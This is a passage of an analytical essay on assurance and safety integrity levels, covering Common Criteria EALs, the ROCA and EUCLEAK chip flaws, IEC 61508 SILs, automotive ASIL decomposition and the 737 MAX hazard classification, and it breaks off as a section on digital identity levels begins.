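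Even that reading may understate the benefit of higher levels. Researchers look hardest for flaws in widely used and security-critical products, and vendors of such products may also be more likely to seek high levels. If so, the extra attention could hide a real benefit. The software also counted flaws anywhere in a product because it couldn't identify which part the laboratory had examined. For example, the evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect to the local network. A flaw in the camera's network interface would count against the certificate, although the laboratory had probably never tested that interface.

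Five of the nine components track severity slightly better than the EAL does, but this is a weak argument for publishing the components instead of the level. The largest gap is between a correlation of −0.28 for the EAL and −0.35 for a component, and the authors did not test whether any of the gaps could be due to chance. Only products with at least one vulnerability have an average severity, and the published p-values imply that the EAL figure is based on about 180 of them. With so few products, the EAL's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to −0.41, a range that includes the correlations of all five components.

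The samples also differ from row to row because the team could not recover every rating for every certificate. The figures on the number of vulnerabilities are based on 3,371 certificates for functional specification, 2,927 for the EAL and 1,684 for flaw handling. An EAL is a fixed bundle of these same ratings, so a product with a high EAL usually has high component ratings too, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

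The correlations exclude smartcards because the smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database, which had only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified cards. *Chain of trust*, a follow-up study by Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), reports that smartcards account for 32% of all certificates and 72% of the active ones at EAL4 or above. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about the products most often certified at high levels.

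The study also does not show that better ratings cause milder flaws. Configuration management had the strongest correlation with severity, but careful tracking of files and changes may be a sign of a well-run company, or may be more common in types of product whose flaws tend to be mild. Janovsky and colleagues did not attempt a fair comparison of the formats, which would require predicting vulnerabilities in the same new products twice, once from the EAL alone and once from all the components together.

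### ROCA

For smartcards and other security chips, most of the evidence comes from individual failures. Two of the best documented involve Infineon, a German manufacturer whose chips are in passports, identity cards, login keys and PCs.

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw in the software library that Infineon's chips used to generate RSA keys. An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and the key is safe only as long as nobody can work out the primes from it. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which made it feasible to work them out from the public key alone, without access to the chip. In the worst case, this cost $76 in rented computing time for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

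The smartcard chip was certified at EAL5+ and the PC version, called a trusted platform module (TPM), at EAL4+, according to RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017). Certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012, and the researchers found it in January 2017. They noticed a statistical pattern in a large number of keys that the cards had generated, a check that any evaluator could have run. They did not open a chip or read any of Infineon's code.

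Under Common Criteria, evaluators have little reason to welcome that kind of outside scrutiny. They score how hard an attack would be, and the score rises if the attacker would need confidential design documents. Keeping a design secret can therefore improve a product's rating while making flaws harder for outsiders to find.

The certificates were also little help in identifying the affected cards. The Estonian government learned only in early September 2017 that its identity cards were affected, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online. An Austrian company had sent an incident report to all EU members in June, but the report named two products from another card supplier and not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's card had its own certificate and a different certified chip, but it used the same library as those products.

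Janovsky and colleagues later searched the certification documents and found 16 certificates directly linked to the flaw, plus 119 that referred to those 16. *Chain of trust* found that 77 certified products relied, directly or indirectly, on one chip with the flawed library, more than on any other component. The Estonian government needed a list of the components in each certified product, which neither a level nor a profile of grades would have provided.

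### EUCLEAK

The other flaw went undetected for longer, through 14 years and about 80 evaluations, before Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found it in Infineon's chips. Since version 3 of the standard, the AVA_VAN component has graded vulnerability analysis from 1 to 5 according to the strength of the attacker that the product must resist. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes Roche's breakdown, which gives AVA_VAN 4 for the TPMs and AVA_VAN 5, the maximum, for the other chips. The reader thought the case undermined trust in the certification process as well as in Infineon.

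The flaw concerned ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. To sign a message, the chip picks a secret random number *k*, which it must use only once. From *k*, the private key *d* and a digest *h* of the message, it computes a signature made up of two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

and *N* is a public constant. An attacker who learns *k* for a single signature can solve this equation for the private key, since *d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *N*.

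Infineon's library computed *k*⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time on the chip varied with the numbers it processed. The library first multiplied *k* by a random mask to disguise it, but the mask was too short. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and recovered *k* from the timing. An attacker has to open the device, record it for a few minutes, and then run about a day of computation. If the device is a YubiKey, which people use to log in to websites, the attacker gets a working clone of the login key.

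Roche demonstrated the complete attack on a YubiKey and a smartcard and saw signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products. He suspects that every Infineon chip that uses the company's own library is vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it developed a patch.

The evaluators appear to have missed a weakness that the rest of the field had also missed. Laboratories have access to the source code during these evaluations, whereas Roche had to work out the algorithm from outside, in bursts over about two years. But nobody seems to have published an attack of this kind on this algorithm before. Roche quotes a 2020 academic paper that called the algorithm safe in this context, to the best of its authors' knowledge.

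For the same reason, the 80 evaluations provided much less assurance than 80 independent checks would have. Many covered successive versions of the same chips with the same library, and they relied on a common body of knowledge about attacks. A profile listing the components next to the EAL would not have helped a buyer, because the vulnerability analysis rating was too optimistic.

The case doesn't show that the high ratings were worthless, though, because a product can fall short of its rating and still be better than the alternatives. The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and expertise, and Roche advises owners to keep using their vulnerable keys because they still protect against phishing. He also prefers a vulnerable product with a security chip to a product without one.

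### The United States gives up levels

By the time of these discoveries, the US scheme had stopped using EALs for other reasons. Corsec, a certification consultancy, says in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* that vendors used to choose a level partly by looking at their competitors. This led to an "arms race" up to EAL4+, the highest level that other countries would recognise. Evaluations became slower and more expensive. Buyers came to expect a high number but couldn't rely on it, because two laboratories could reach very different results on the same product, depending on what they chose to measure. Officials gave this inconsistency as one reason for the change, according to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*.

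NIAP announced the change in 2009. Until then, its protection profiles had been graded by robustness, and Carothers (2009) reported in *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* that the medium grade would be dropped. NSA also withdrew a high-robustness profile for separation kernels, which are small operating system cores that keep programs strictly apart. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with upkeep, scalability, cost and complexity when vendors applied the profile to complex commercial platforms.

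From early 2010, NIAP accepted only products that claimed to meet a US protection profile. But if no profile existed for a type of product, the vendor could get an evaluation at EAL2 at most, according to Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010). According to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a vendor's guide, the US scheme ended EAL-based evaluations completely in 2013.

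NIAP stopped grading products, rather than replacing the single level with several separate grades. Under the new system, a firewall, for example, must meet every requirement in its protection profile to be certified as conforming, and its vendor gets no credit for exceeding them.

The instructions to the laboratories changed most. Corsec writes that the assurance requirements in the new profiles resembled those of EAL1 but came with specific directions for testing each security function. It argues that the total evidence could exceed what EAL2 required and in places matched EAL4. Corsec is paid to help vendors through evaluations, so it has an interest in describing them as demanding. But its account also explains why many people, who were used to judging by the EAL number, thought standards had been lowered.

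The habit of reading an EAL as a grade has persisted. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, by the security software company Keyfactor, explains that most of the newer profiles define no EAL. The specification for such an evaluation may still include the words "EAL 1", and Keyfactor warns readers not to take this for a low grade, because it is what the profile requires.

Critics accepted the idea but complained that the profiles came slowly. Cisco wrote in 2011 that governments did much, and sometimes all, of the writing, which delayed the work and produced requirements that did not fit vendors' products. It proposed a dozen communities of vendors, laboratories and officials, each writing profiles for one area, such as wireless equipment or operating systems. The delay mattered more than before because a vendor without a suitable profile could no longer choose a higher EAL instead. Unlike a level,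 a mark cannot be given to a new kind of product until someone has written the requirements for it.

### The 2014 recognition arrangement

The US rule also strained the international recognition arrangement, and Route Fifty called it a step back from mutual recognition. The members responded by moving together towards the American approach. At a meeting in Paris in September 2012, they agreed to develop collaborative protection profiles, written jointly by government agencies, vendors and laboratories from several countries. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) says that these profiles should make results "repeatable, comparable, effective". All the members supported the profiles, but two objected to the plan's EAL2 limit on recognition for evaluations that did not use them.

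The arrangement that members ratified in September 2014 made the plan binding. Members must now recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4 if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, but otherwise only up to EAL2. This removed most of the reward for the arms race that Corsec describes. The levels remain in the standard, and countries may still use them at home or make separate agreements.

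Nobody has shown that the new system produces safer products. Janovsky and colleagues did not compare products that met a profile with products that earned a level, and their complaints about secrecy apply to both. When a vendor updates a certified product, for instance, the analysis of newly discovered flaws stays confidential. In several of the 25 updates they examined, known vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluated scope, and customers can't see the reasoning.

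A pass also depends heavily on what the requirements cover. The testing laboratory atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that NIAP tightened its rules in February 2025, so that a protection profile must now include a product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". Without such a rule, the maker of a malware scanner could get a certificate for the scanner's encrypted login and audit log even if nobody had tested whether it detects malware. Vendors in the 2000s could do much the same by narrowing the target of evaluation, so the move to passes had not ended the practice.

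Marks do make it easier to raise the standard for everyone at once. NIAP is now adding a requirement for quantum-resistant cryptography to its profiles, and its 2025 schedule had products with that cryptography reaching users in late fiscal year 2026. Once a profile includes the requirement, every new product of that type must meet it, whereas under a scale of levels some vendors could have stayed at a lower one.

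### Why Europe kept levels

By contrast, the European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three levels for certificates: basic, substantial and high. Under the Act, the level should match the risk of the product's intended use. The EU's version of Common Criteria, called EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and offers only the upper two levels. National schemes had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way, after which EUCC replaced them for the products it covers.

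EUCC bases a certificate's level on only one component of the bundle, AVA_VAN, which concerns resistance to attack, and not on the EAL. The level is "substantial" if the product reached AVA_VAN 1 or 2, and "high" if it reached 3, 4 or 5. This collapse rule is easier to explain than an EAL, because a buyer usually wants to know how strong an attacker the product can withstand. The other components still count indirectly. From AVA_VAN 3 upwards, for example, the evaluator must have the source code and a detailed design, since a serious search for vulnerabilities depends on them.

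The table from *sec-certs* only slightly supports this choice, since severity correlates at −0.34 with vulnerability analysis and −0.28 with the EAL. The two European levels are also coarse. "High" covers everything from a product that resists attackers with slightly more than basic means to a chip that should withstand a specialised laboratory. EUCC therefore puts both the level and the AVA_VAN number on the product's label, so a buyer who knows the scale can tell these products apart.

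The EU probably kept levels partly for legal reasons. The Cybersecurity Act provides for many certification schemes for products, services and processes, and three shared levels let lawmakers and buyers set a minimum without knowing the details of each scheme. A protection profile for firewalls can't set a minimum for a cloud service.

The European market also differs in that security chips are a large part of it. All the Infineon certificates in Roche's tally come from the German or Dutch schemes. An attacker can physically hold such a chip, so the difference between a brief search for known weaknesses and months of measurement matters to a bank or a passport office. European countries already had a separate agreement, SOG-IS, to recognise high-level evaluations of these products, and a limit of EAL2 would have made little sense for such chips.

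The European and American approaches overlap. Europe accepts protection profiles, and *Common Criteria Evaluation* describes plans to work with certificates both with and without an EAL. Under EUCC, evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5 are normally available only for certain kinds of hardware or for products that follow an approved profile. Europe therefore mostly reserves its highest levels for products where laboratories have agreed on what to test, which is also what the Americans wanted from their profiles.

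Neither approach would have caught EUCLEAK, whose chips would have counted as "high" in Europe. Under EUCC, the certificate holder must analyse the impact of a new vulnerability, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. This is a limited remedy for chips already in use, because in most cases nobody can update the library in the field. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, released firmware with its own library in May 2024, but keys it had already sold remain vulnerable because they can't be upgraded.

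## Safety integrity levels: one number for failure rates and working methods

Each of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, whereas an EAL does not predict how often a product will fail. The level also determines which working methods the standard recommends, with stricter methods at higher levels. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard for all industries, and a later one, IEC 61511, adapts it for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites.

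### From a pressure vessel to a SIL

Suppose gas flows into a vessel that could burst if the pressure rose too high. A control system regulates the pressure, and a separate safety system stands by in case the control system fails. In the safety system, a sensor measures the pressure, a small computer called a logic solver compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the gas if the pressure exceeds that limit. This whole action, from measuring the pressure to closing the valve, is the safety function, and the SIL applies to that whole function.

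The plant's owner derives the SIL from how much risk the function must remove. If the pressure would pass the limit once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years, the function may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, a probability of 0.0005. This falls in the SIL 3 band of the first of the standard's two scales, both given in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000).

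| SIL | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first scale is for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as the shut-off valve. The second is for functions it needs more often or all the time. The scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year.

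SIL 3 is a demanding target. *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences* (Keswick, 2019) says that most functions in non-nuclear process plants need only SIL 1 or SIL 2. Keswick takes a call for SIL 4 as a sign that something is wrong with the analysis or that the owner should redesign the process.

The derived SIL is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If the owner expected the pressure to pass the limit once in 50 years instead of once in ten, the function would be allowed to fail one time in 400, and the target would drop to SIL 2. Redmill also points out a legal difficulty in the United Kingdom, where companies must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Nobody knows what is practicable until engineers have compared designs and costs, but the owner has to set the SIL before that.

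### Three tests behind one number

Once engineers have designed the system, the SIL changes from a target into a claim about what they have built. Coleman's *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions* explains that this claim has to pass three separate tests. Coleman works for Emerson, which makes valves for such systems.

The first test concerns random hardware failure, such as a valve sticking open. Suppose this happens about once in 500 years and nobody can tell until someone tries to close the valve. If staff test it every three months, a stuck valve stays undetected for six weeks on average. The chance that it is stuck when needed is therefore 0.002 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.00025. If the sensor adds 0.0001 and the logic solver 0.00005, the total is 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band and meets the owner's target.

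That result depends on maintenance as much as on the equipment. If staff tested the valve only once a year, its share would rise to 0.001 and the total to 0.00115, which is SIL 2. According to Coleman, the part that acts on the process, here the valve, accounts for at least half of the dangerous undetected failures. Sensors and logic solvers check themselves constantly, but a shut-off valve may stay in one position for years.

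The second test covers architecture, meaning how many faults the hardware can have and still do its job. It guards against overly optimistic failure figures. Some standards base the required redundancy partly on the share of a device's failures that are harmless or that the system detects. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the railway industry, calls these rules "somewhat arbitrary" but says they address the "unknown unknowns".

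The third test, systematic capability, covers mistakes in specification, design and software. A program with a bug fails every time the same conditions recur, so these failures aren't random. The standard has no way to measure such mistakes in advance, so it grades the methods developers used to avoid them.

| Test | Finding for the shut-off system | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure | Probability of 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
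| Architecture | One valve, no backup | SIL 2 |
| Systematic capability | Developers used SIL 2 methods | SIL 2 |

The lowest result governs, so the engineers can claim only SIL 2. The system misses its target even though its calculated failure probability is lower than the owner required. A second valve might raise the architecture to SIL 3, but the claim would stay at SIL 2 until someone also dealt with the development methods. An outsider who reads "SIL 2" can't tell which of the three tests held the system back, or whether its hardware is ten times more reliable than the label suggests.

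The lowest rating among a system's parts also limits the systematic capability of the whole system. In Coleman's example, a logic solver capable of SIL 3, a sensor capable of SIL 2 and a valve capable of SIL 1 can together reach SIL 1 at most, whatever their calculated probability of failure. The probabilities of random failure, however, add up. Three devices that each fail with a probability of 0.0005 are individually within SIL 3, but together they have a probability of 0.0015, which is SIL 2, so a plant that buys only SIL 3 devices can still end up with a SIL 2 function.

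### How much testing each band would take

A sceptical owner might ignore the methods and test only the finished system. If a function fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the true failure probability is no higher than *p*, the owner must bring that chance below 1%, which takes about 4.6 ÷ *p* consecutive successes.

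IEC 61508 includes a table of this kind, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it. The figures below are for the stricter edge of each band. The figures for the looser edge are a tenth as large.

| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Years for a single copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 4.6 million | 525 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 46 million | 5,250 |
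| 3 | 46,000 | 460 million | 52,500 |
| 4 | 460,000 | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

(The reproduced table has 460,000 hours for SIL 1, apparently a slip, since it requires 3 million hours for only 95% confidence.)

Testing is more practical for the shut-off system than the last column suggests. If a laboratory could simulate one pressure emergency a minute, 46,000 of them would take 32 days. But a test of a function that works continuously has to cover hours of operation, so the only way to speed it up is to run many copies or a faster simulation.

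Daniels and Tudor list further conditions. Nobody may change the software during the test, the test conditions must match real use, and the testers must start again after any failure. Even then, past performance may be a poor guide to future performance. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020.

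Aviation has the best-known requirement of this sort, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the figure reasonable, since it implies about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They object that nobody can show that a system meets it.

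They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for another billion hours without failure must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years. After a more realistic test of 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that the program will last another million hours is about one in a thousand. Much greater confidence after such a test must come mostly from something other than the test.

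Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion by a different calculation. They take a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, so its average time to failure is ten billion hours. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because they estimate from data on six programs that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

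Littlewood and Strigini explain that later fixes improve a program less, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the ones that remain cause failures less often. By the time testers of one command and control system had fixed 40 failures, they had run the software for 22 times its average time to failure at that point. By 130 failures, they had run it for 70 times the average.

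Computers have since become much faster, so simulated tests can now be far longer. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but say that after a billion simulated hours the main doubt shifts to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the answers was correct.

### Working methods without a failure rate

Nobody can show by testing that software meets the upper bands, so claims about software rely mostly on how developers worked. IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each level, such as programming rules, module testing, automated code analysis and mathematical proof. A reader would naturally assume that software developed with the SIL 3 techniques fails at a SIL 3 rate.

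In a short article, *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) says there is "no technical basis" for that link. One reason is that the number of faults grows with the size of the program. Good commercial practice leaves about three faults in every thousand lines of code, so the same techniques might leave three faults in a thousand-line program and 3,000 in a million-line one. The developers of both programs can claim the same level for their methods, although the larger program is likely to fail far more often.

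Bishop tested the idea on data from a real safety system whose developers had followed SIL 1 methods. They wrote 200,000 lines of code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop used the rate at which they were still finding faults to estimate that one or two dangerous ones remained. If *N* faults remain after *T* hours of testing, the failure rate is at most *N* ÷ (*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. Final testing lasted 1,060 hours, so this formula guaranteed an average of only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

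The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the estimate was cautious. But even Bishop's most generous assumption gave an estimate of 14,000 hours, well short of SIL 1. This is a single project, though Bishop calls it fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. The system was still safe enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the harm a failure could do.

Bishop would keep the levels for software but redefine each one as the chance that no dangerous faults remain. After 10,000 hours of testing, that chance would need to be about 73% for SIL 1 and 99.97% for SIL 4. Developers would then at least have a target that their methods are meant to achieve.

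The aviation standard DO-178C warns that developing software to a certain level does not imply a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor, who quote the warning, prefer this position because they think the statistics make unjustified assumptions about software. Littlewood and Strigini find it unsatisfactory. In 1993 they calculated that a method that had met its target on all of its *n* earlier projects has a probability of (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) of meeting it on the next one. After ten successes, there is a one in twelve chance of missing the target. In their view, leaving the failure rate out of a standard hides that uncertainty without removing it.

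By 2011 they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what the methods for a given SIL allow anyone to claim about the finished system.

### When the level becomes a label

Some suppliers also assign SILs to things that can't have them. In 2000, Redmill was already hearing people say "This is a SIL 3 pump." A pump has no SIL, because a failure that is dangerous in one plant may be harmless in another. A pump that feeds cooling water to a reactor is dangerous if it stops, whereas one that feeds fuel to a fire-prone boiler may be dangerous if it fails to stop. The supplier could instead describe the pump's failure record, how its makers developed and tested it, and who checked their work.

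In 2022, Abbott Risk Consulting was still warning railway engineers about "widespread misunderstanding" of SILs. Its guide advises suppliers to say that a product can perform specific functions at SIL 4 if customers install, operate and maintain it correctly, rather than that the product is SIL 4. The longer wording is less useful in an advertisement, but it states the scope that the short label leaves out.

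Even a correct SIL covers only the danger that a function fails to act. A fire protection system that works perfectly in a fire can still kill people if it releases a smothering gas into an occupied room when there is no fire, and Redmill complains that advice on SILs usually ignores such hazards. A SIL also does not measure how fast a system recovers, which may matter more than how often it fails. For an emergency radio link, occasional brief interruptions may matter little, while a single long one could be fatal. Redmill mentions an air traffic control system that crashed after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart.

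Readers also need to know which standard a SIL comes from. Redmill compares three:

- IEC 61508 derives the level from the amount of risk reduction needed.
- A 1994 guideline from the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) derived it from how hard a car would be to control after a failure, with no failure rates attached.
- The British military standard Def Stan 00-56 used the severity of the possible accident and, for backup functions, also the failure probability of the first function.

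Railway standards have given SIL 0 different meanings. Abbott Risk Consulting reports that one standard used it for the lowest grade of safety function, while two others used it for functions unrelated to safety.

Such differences can lead to dangerous shortcuts. In a discussion of IEC 61508, someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". Def Stan 00-56 did allow combinations, such as two independent SIL 3 components joined by a SIL 4 part, but only under strict rules. IEC 61508 had no rule for such combinations at the time.

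### Splitting a level between two parts

Carmakers now routinely combine several ratings into one level. Their standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazard for how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. A hazard gets ASIL D only if it has the worst rating on all three, and one step down on any of them lowers the result to C. Combining the ratings this way lets one offset another. A hazard that could kill and that no driver could control may need only ASIL A if the situation is rare enough.

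ASIL D development is expensive, so the standard allows a method called decomposition. Suppose a car must never brake hard on its own at speed. Engineers can replace a single ASIL D controller with two independent parts that would both have to fail before the car braked by mistake. They can develop both parts to ASIL B, or one to C and the other to A. Each part carries a label such as "B(D)", which gives the level of the methods used to develop it, followed by the level of the original requirement in parentheses. The limits on random hardware failure stay at the original level, so decomposition relaxes only the rules about working methods.

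How often both parts fail together depends on whether their failures are independent. If each part fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If a tenth of the first part's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

Independence is hard to achieve in software. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separate programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than chance would explain. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are difficult, so if one program gets them wrong, another probably will too. A later analysis of the same experiment still found that three programs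 voting on each answer were five to nine times more reliable than a single one. Two parts are therefore better than one, but engineers can't calculate the chance that both fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

### The 737 MAX: the wrong hazard class

Aircraft makers start from a hazard class, which runs from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". The class determines the design assurance level (for software, the DO-178C letter) and so how thoroughly engineers must check a system. If the class is too low, everyone who works from it can follow the rules and still do too little.

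This happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), confirms that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A major failure could make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Boeing chose this class because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

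Boeing had checked that assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer (the horizontal surface at the tail) as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews faced several apparent problems at once. The Lion Air crew received more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes. Boeing had made MCAS active at lower speeds in 2016, and pilots had then reassessed the hazard in the simulator, but its class stayed the same.

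The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel from the US regulator, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), manufacturers seemed to assume that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in that time. The panel found no studies that supported the four seconds, but it did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected something to go wrong.

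The class then determined how much analysis followed. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that "major" did not require Boeing to do two of the more rigorous analyses, which are compulsory only for the two higher classes. One of them, a fault tree, starts with a dangerous event and works back through everything that could cause it. It might well have drawn attention to how one bad sensor was enough to cause such an event. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the class.

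Boeing did classify one MCAS failure condition as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. Its analysis multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself had to reach only one in ten thousand. JATR objected to this arithmetic too. It thought the one in a thousand figure, which comes from guidance on choosing test flights, did not belong in the calculation.

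Stricter programming alone would not have prevented the crashes, since the main faults were in what Boeing had designed MCAS to do. The redesign that the US regulator approved compares both sensors, allows only one activation per event and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer (FAA, 2020). Safe flight also no longer depends on how quickly the crew reacts.

A profile of several ratings would probably not have helped either, because the same assumption about pilots would have influenced most of them. Writing the assumption next to the class, as in "major, if the crew responds within four seconds", might have helped, because a reviewer can question four seconds much more easily than the word "major".

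### What the levels are good for

Most of these critics want to keep the levels. Redmill calls the SIL a useful tool that people could do without, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that it is reasonable in principle to ask for stricter methods where failure would be worse.

The main argument for levels is that safety work is expensive and companies have to decide where to do it. Engineers can spend less where the SIL is low or there is none. Abbott Risk Consulting warns against making everything as safe as possible, because each extra check can malfunction and shut the system down. On a railway, staff may then have to move trains by hand signals and written rules, which is less safe than using the system that stopped. Every later change also requires another round of assurance work, which delays improvements.

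Levels also make it easier for companies to work together. A plant owner, an engineering contractor and a valve maker can write "SIL 2" into their contracts and know roughly what documents, tests and redundancy to expect. Redmill objects that they could write the failure rate instead. That would be more precise, but a failure rate alone doesn't specify how developers should write the software, whose failure rate nobody can measure in advance.

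Companies do not always follow the methods. IEC 61511 contains more than 590 clauses and items to check, and Keswick has assessed projects where nobody had written a safety plan or checked that contractors were competent. Many projects left the independent assessment so late that it led to expensive rework. An independently assessed SIL claim therefore deserves more trust than one that a supplier has only calculated.

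Defenders can also point to the safety records of industries that use such levels. JATR notes that in the five years before its 2019 report, airliners had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Aviation also has strict pilot training, independent accident investigations and decades of experience with similar designs, so this record doesn't show how much the levels contributed.

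A fair test would compare how often functions at different SILs fail in service, after allowing for differences in their use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was "little hard evidence" that the recommended practices improve the chances of success, and that the industry had missed an opportunity to document two decades of experience. They partly blamed commercial secrecy, and GAO met the same obstacle when it asked what Common Criteria evaluations had achieved.

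### Machine learning

Machine learning makes the weakest part of the scheme weaker. The recommended software methods assume that people write a specification, turn it into code and can check the code against the specification. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers learned from data, so a reviewer can read every line of its code and still not know how it will respond to an unusual image. Bishop's estimate of faults per thousand lines has no obvious equivalent for a neural network.

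Testing remains possible, but the conditions Daniels and Tudor list are harder to meet. Each time a developer retrains the model, the count of failure-free hours resets to zero. The test conditions must also match real use, which is difficult when people chose the system because it can handle situations nobody listed in advance.

ISO and IEC addressed the problem in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are yet known. The report also classifies AI by how it is used, since a model that only advises engineers poses less risk than one that controls a machine.

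Engineers can often avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the safety function. In the chemical plant from the first example, a neural network could adjust the gas flow for the best yield, while the sensor, logic solver and valve shut off the gas at a fixed pressure. The SIL would then apply to the shut-off system, and the network would not need one. This works because a simple sensor can detect the dangerous condition. It is much harder with a model that gives medical advice, because recognising a dangerous answer may take as much skill as giving a good one.

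## Digital identity: one level of assurance split into three

In 2003 the US government began grading online logins on a single scale. As with a SIL claim, a login could rate no higher than its weakest part. In 2017 NIST replaced that scale with three separate ones.

The old scale covered two different checks. The first is identity proofing. When someone opens an account, an agency may want evidence of who they are, such as a driving licence. The second is authentication, where the agency wants evidence on later visits that the visitor is the person who opened the account, such as a password or a code from a phone. Either check can fail without the other. A thief with a stolen password can get into an account even if its owner proved their identity with a passport. Strong authentication also doesn't stop a fraudster from logging in to an account they opened with a forged licence.

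### The four levels

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, created the scale in memorandum M-04-04, *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (Bolten, 2003). The memorandum defined assurance as confidence in both checks together. Agencies had to assign every online transaction that required a login to one of four levels.

| Level | Confidence in the user's identity | One of OMB's examples |
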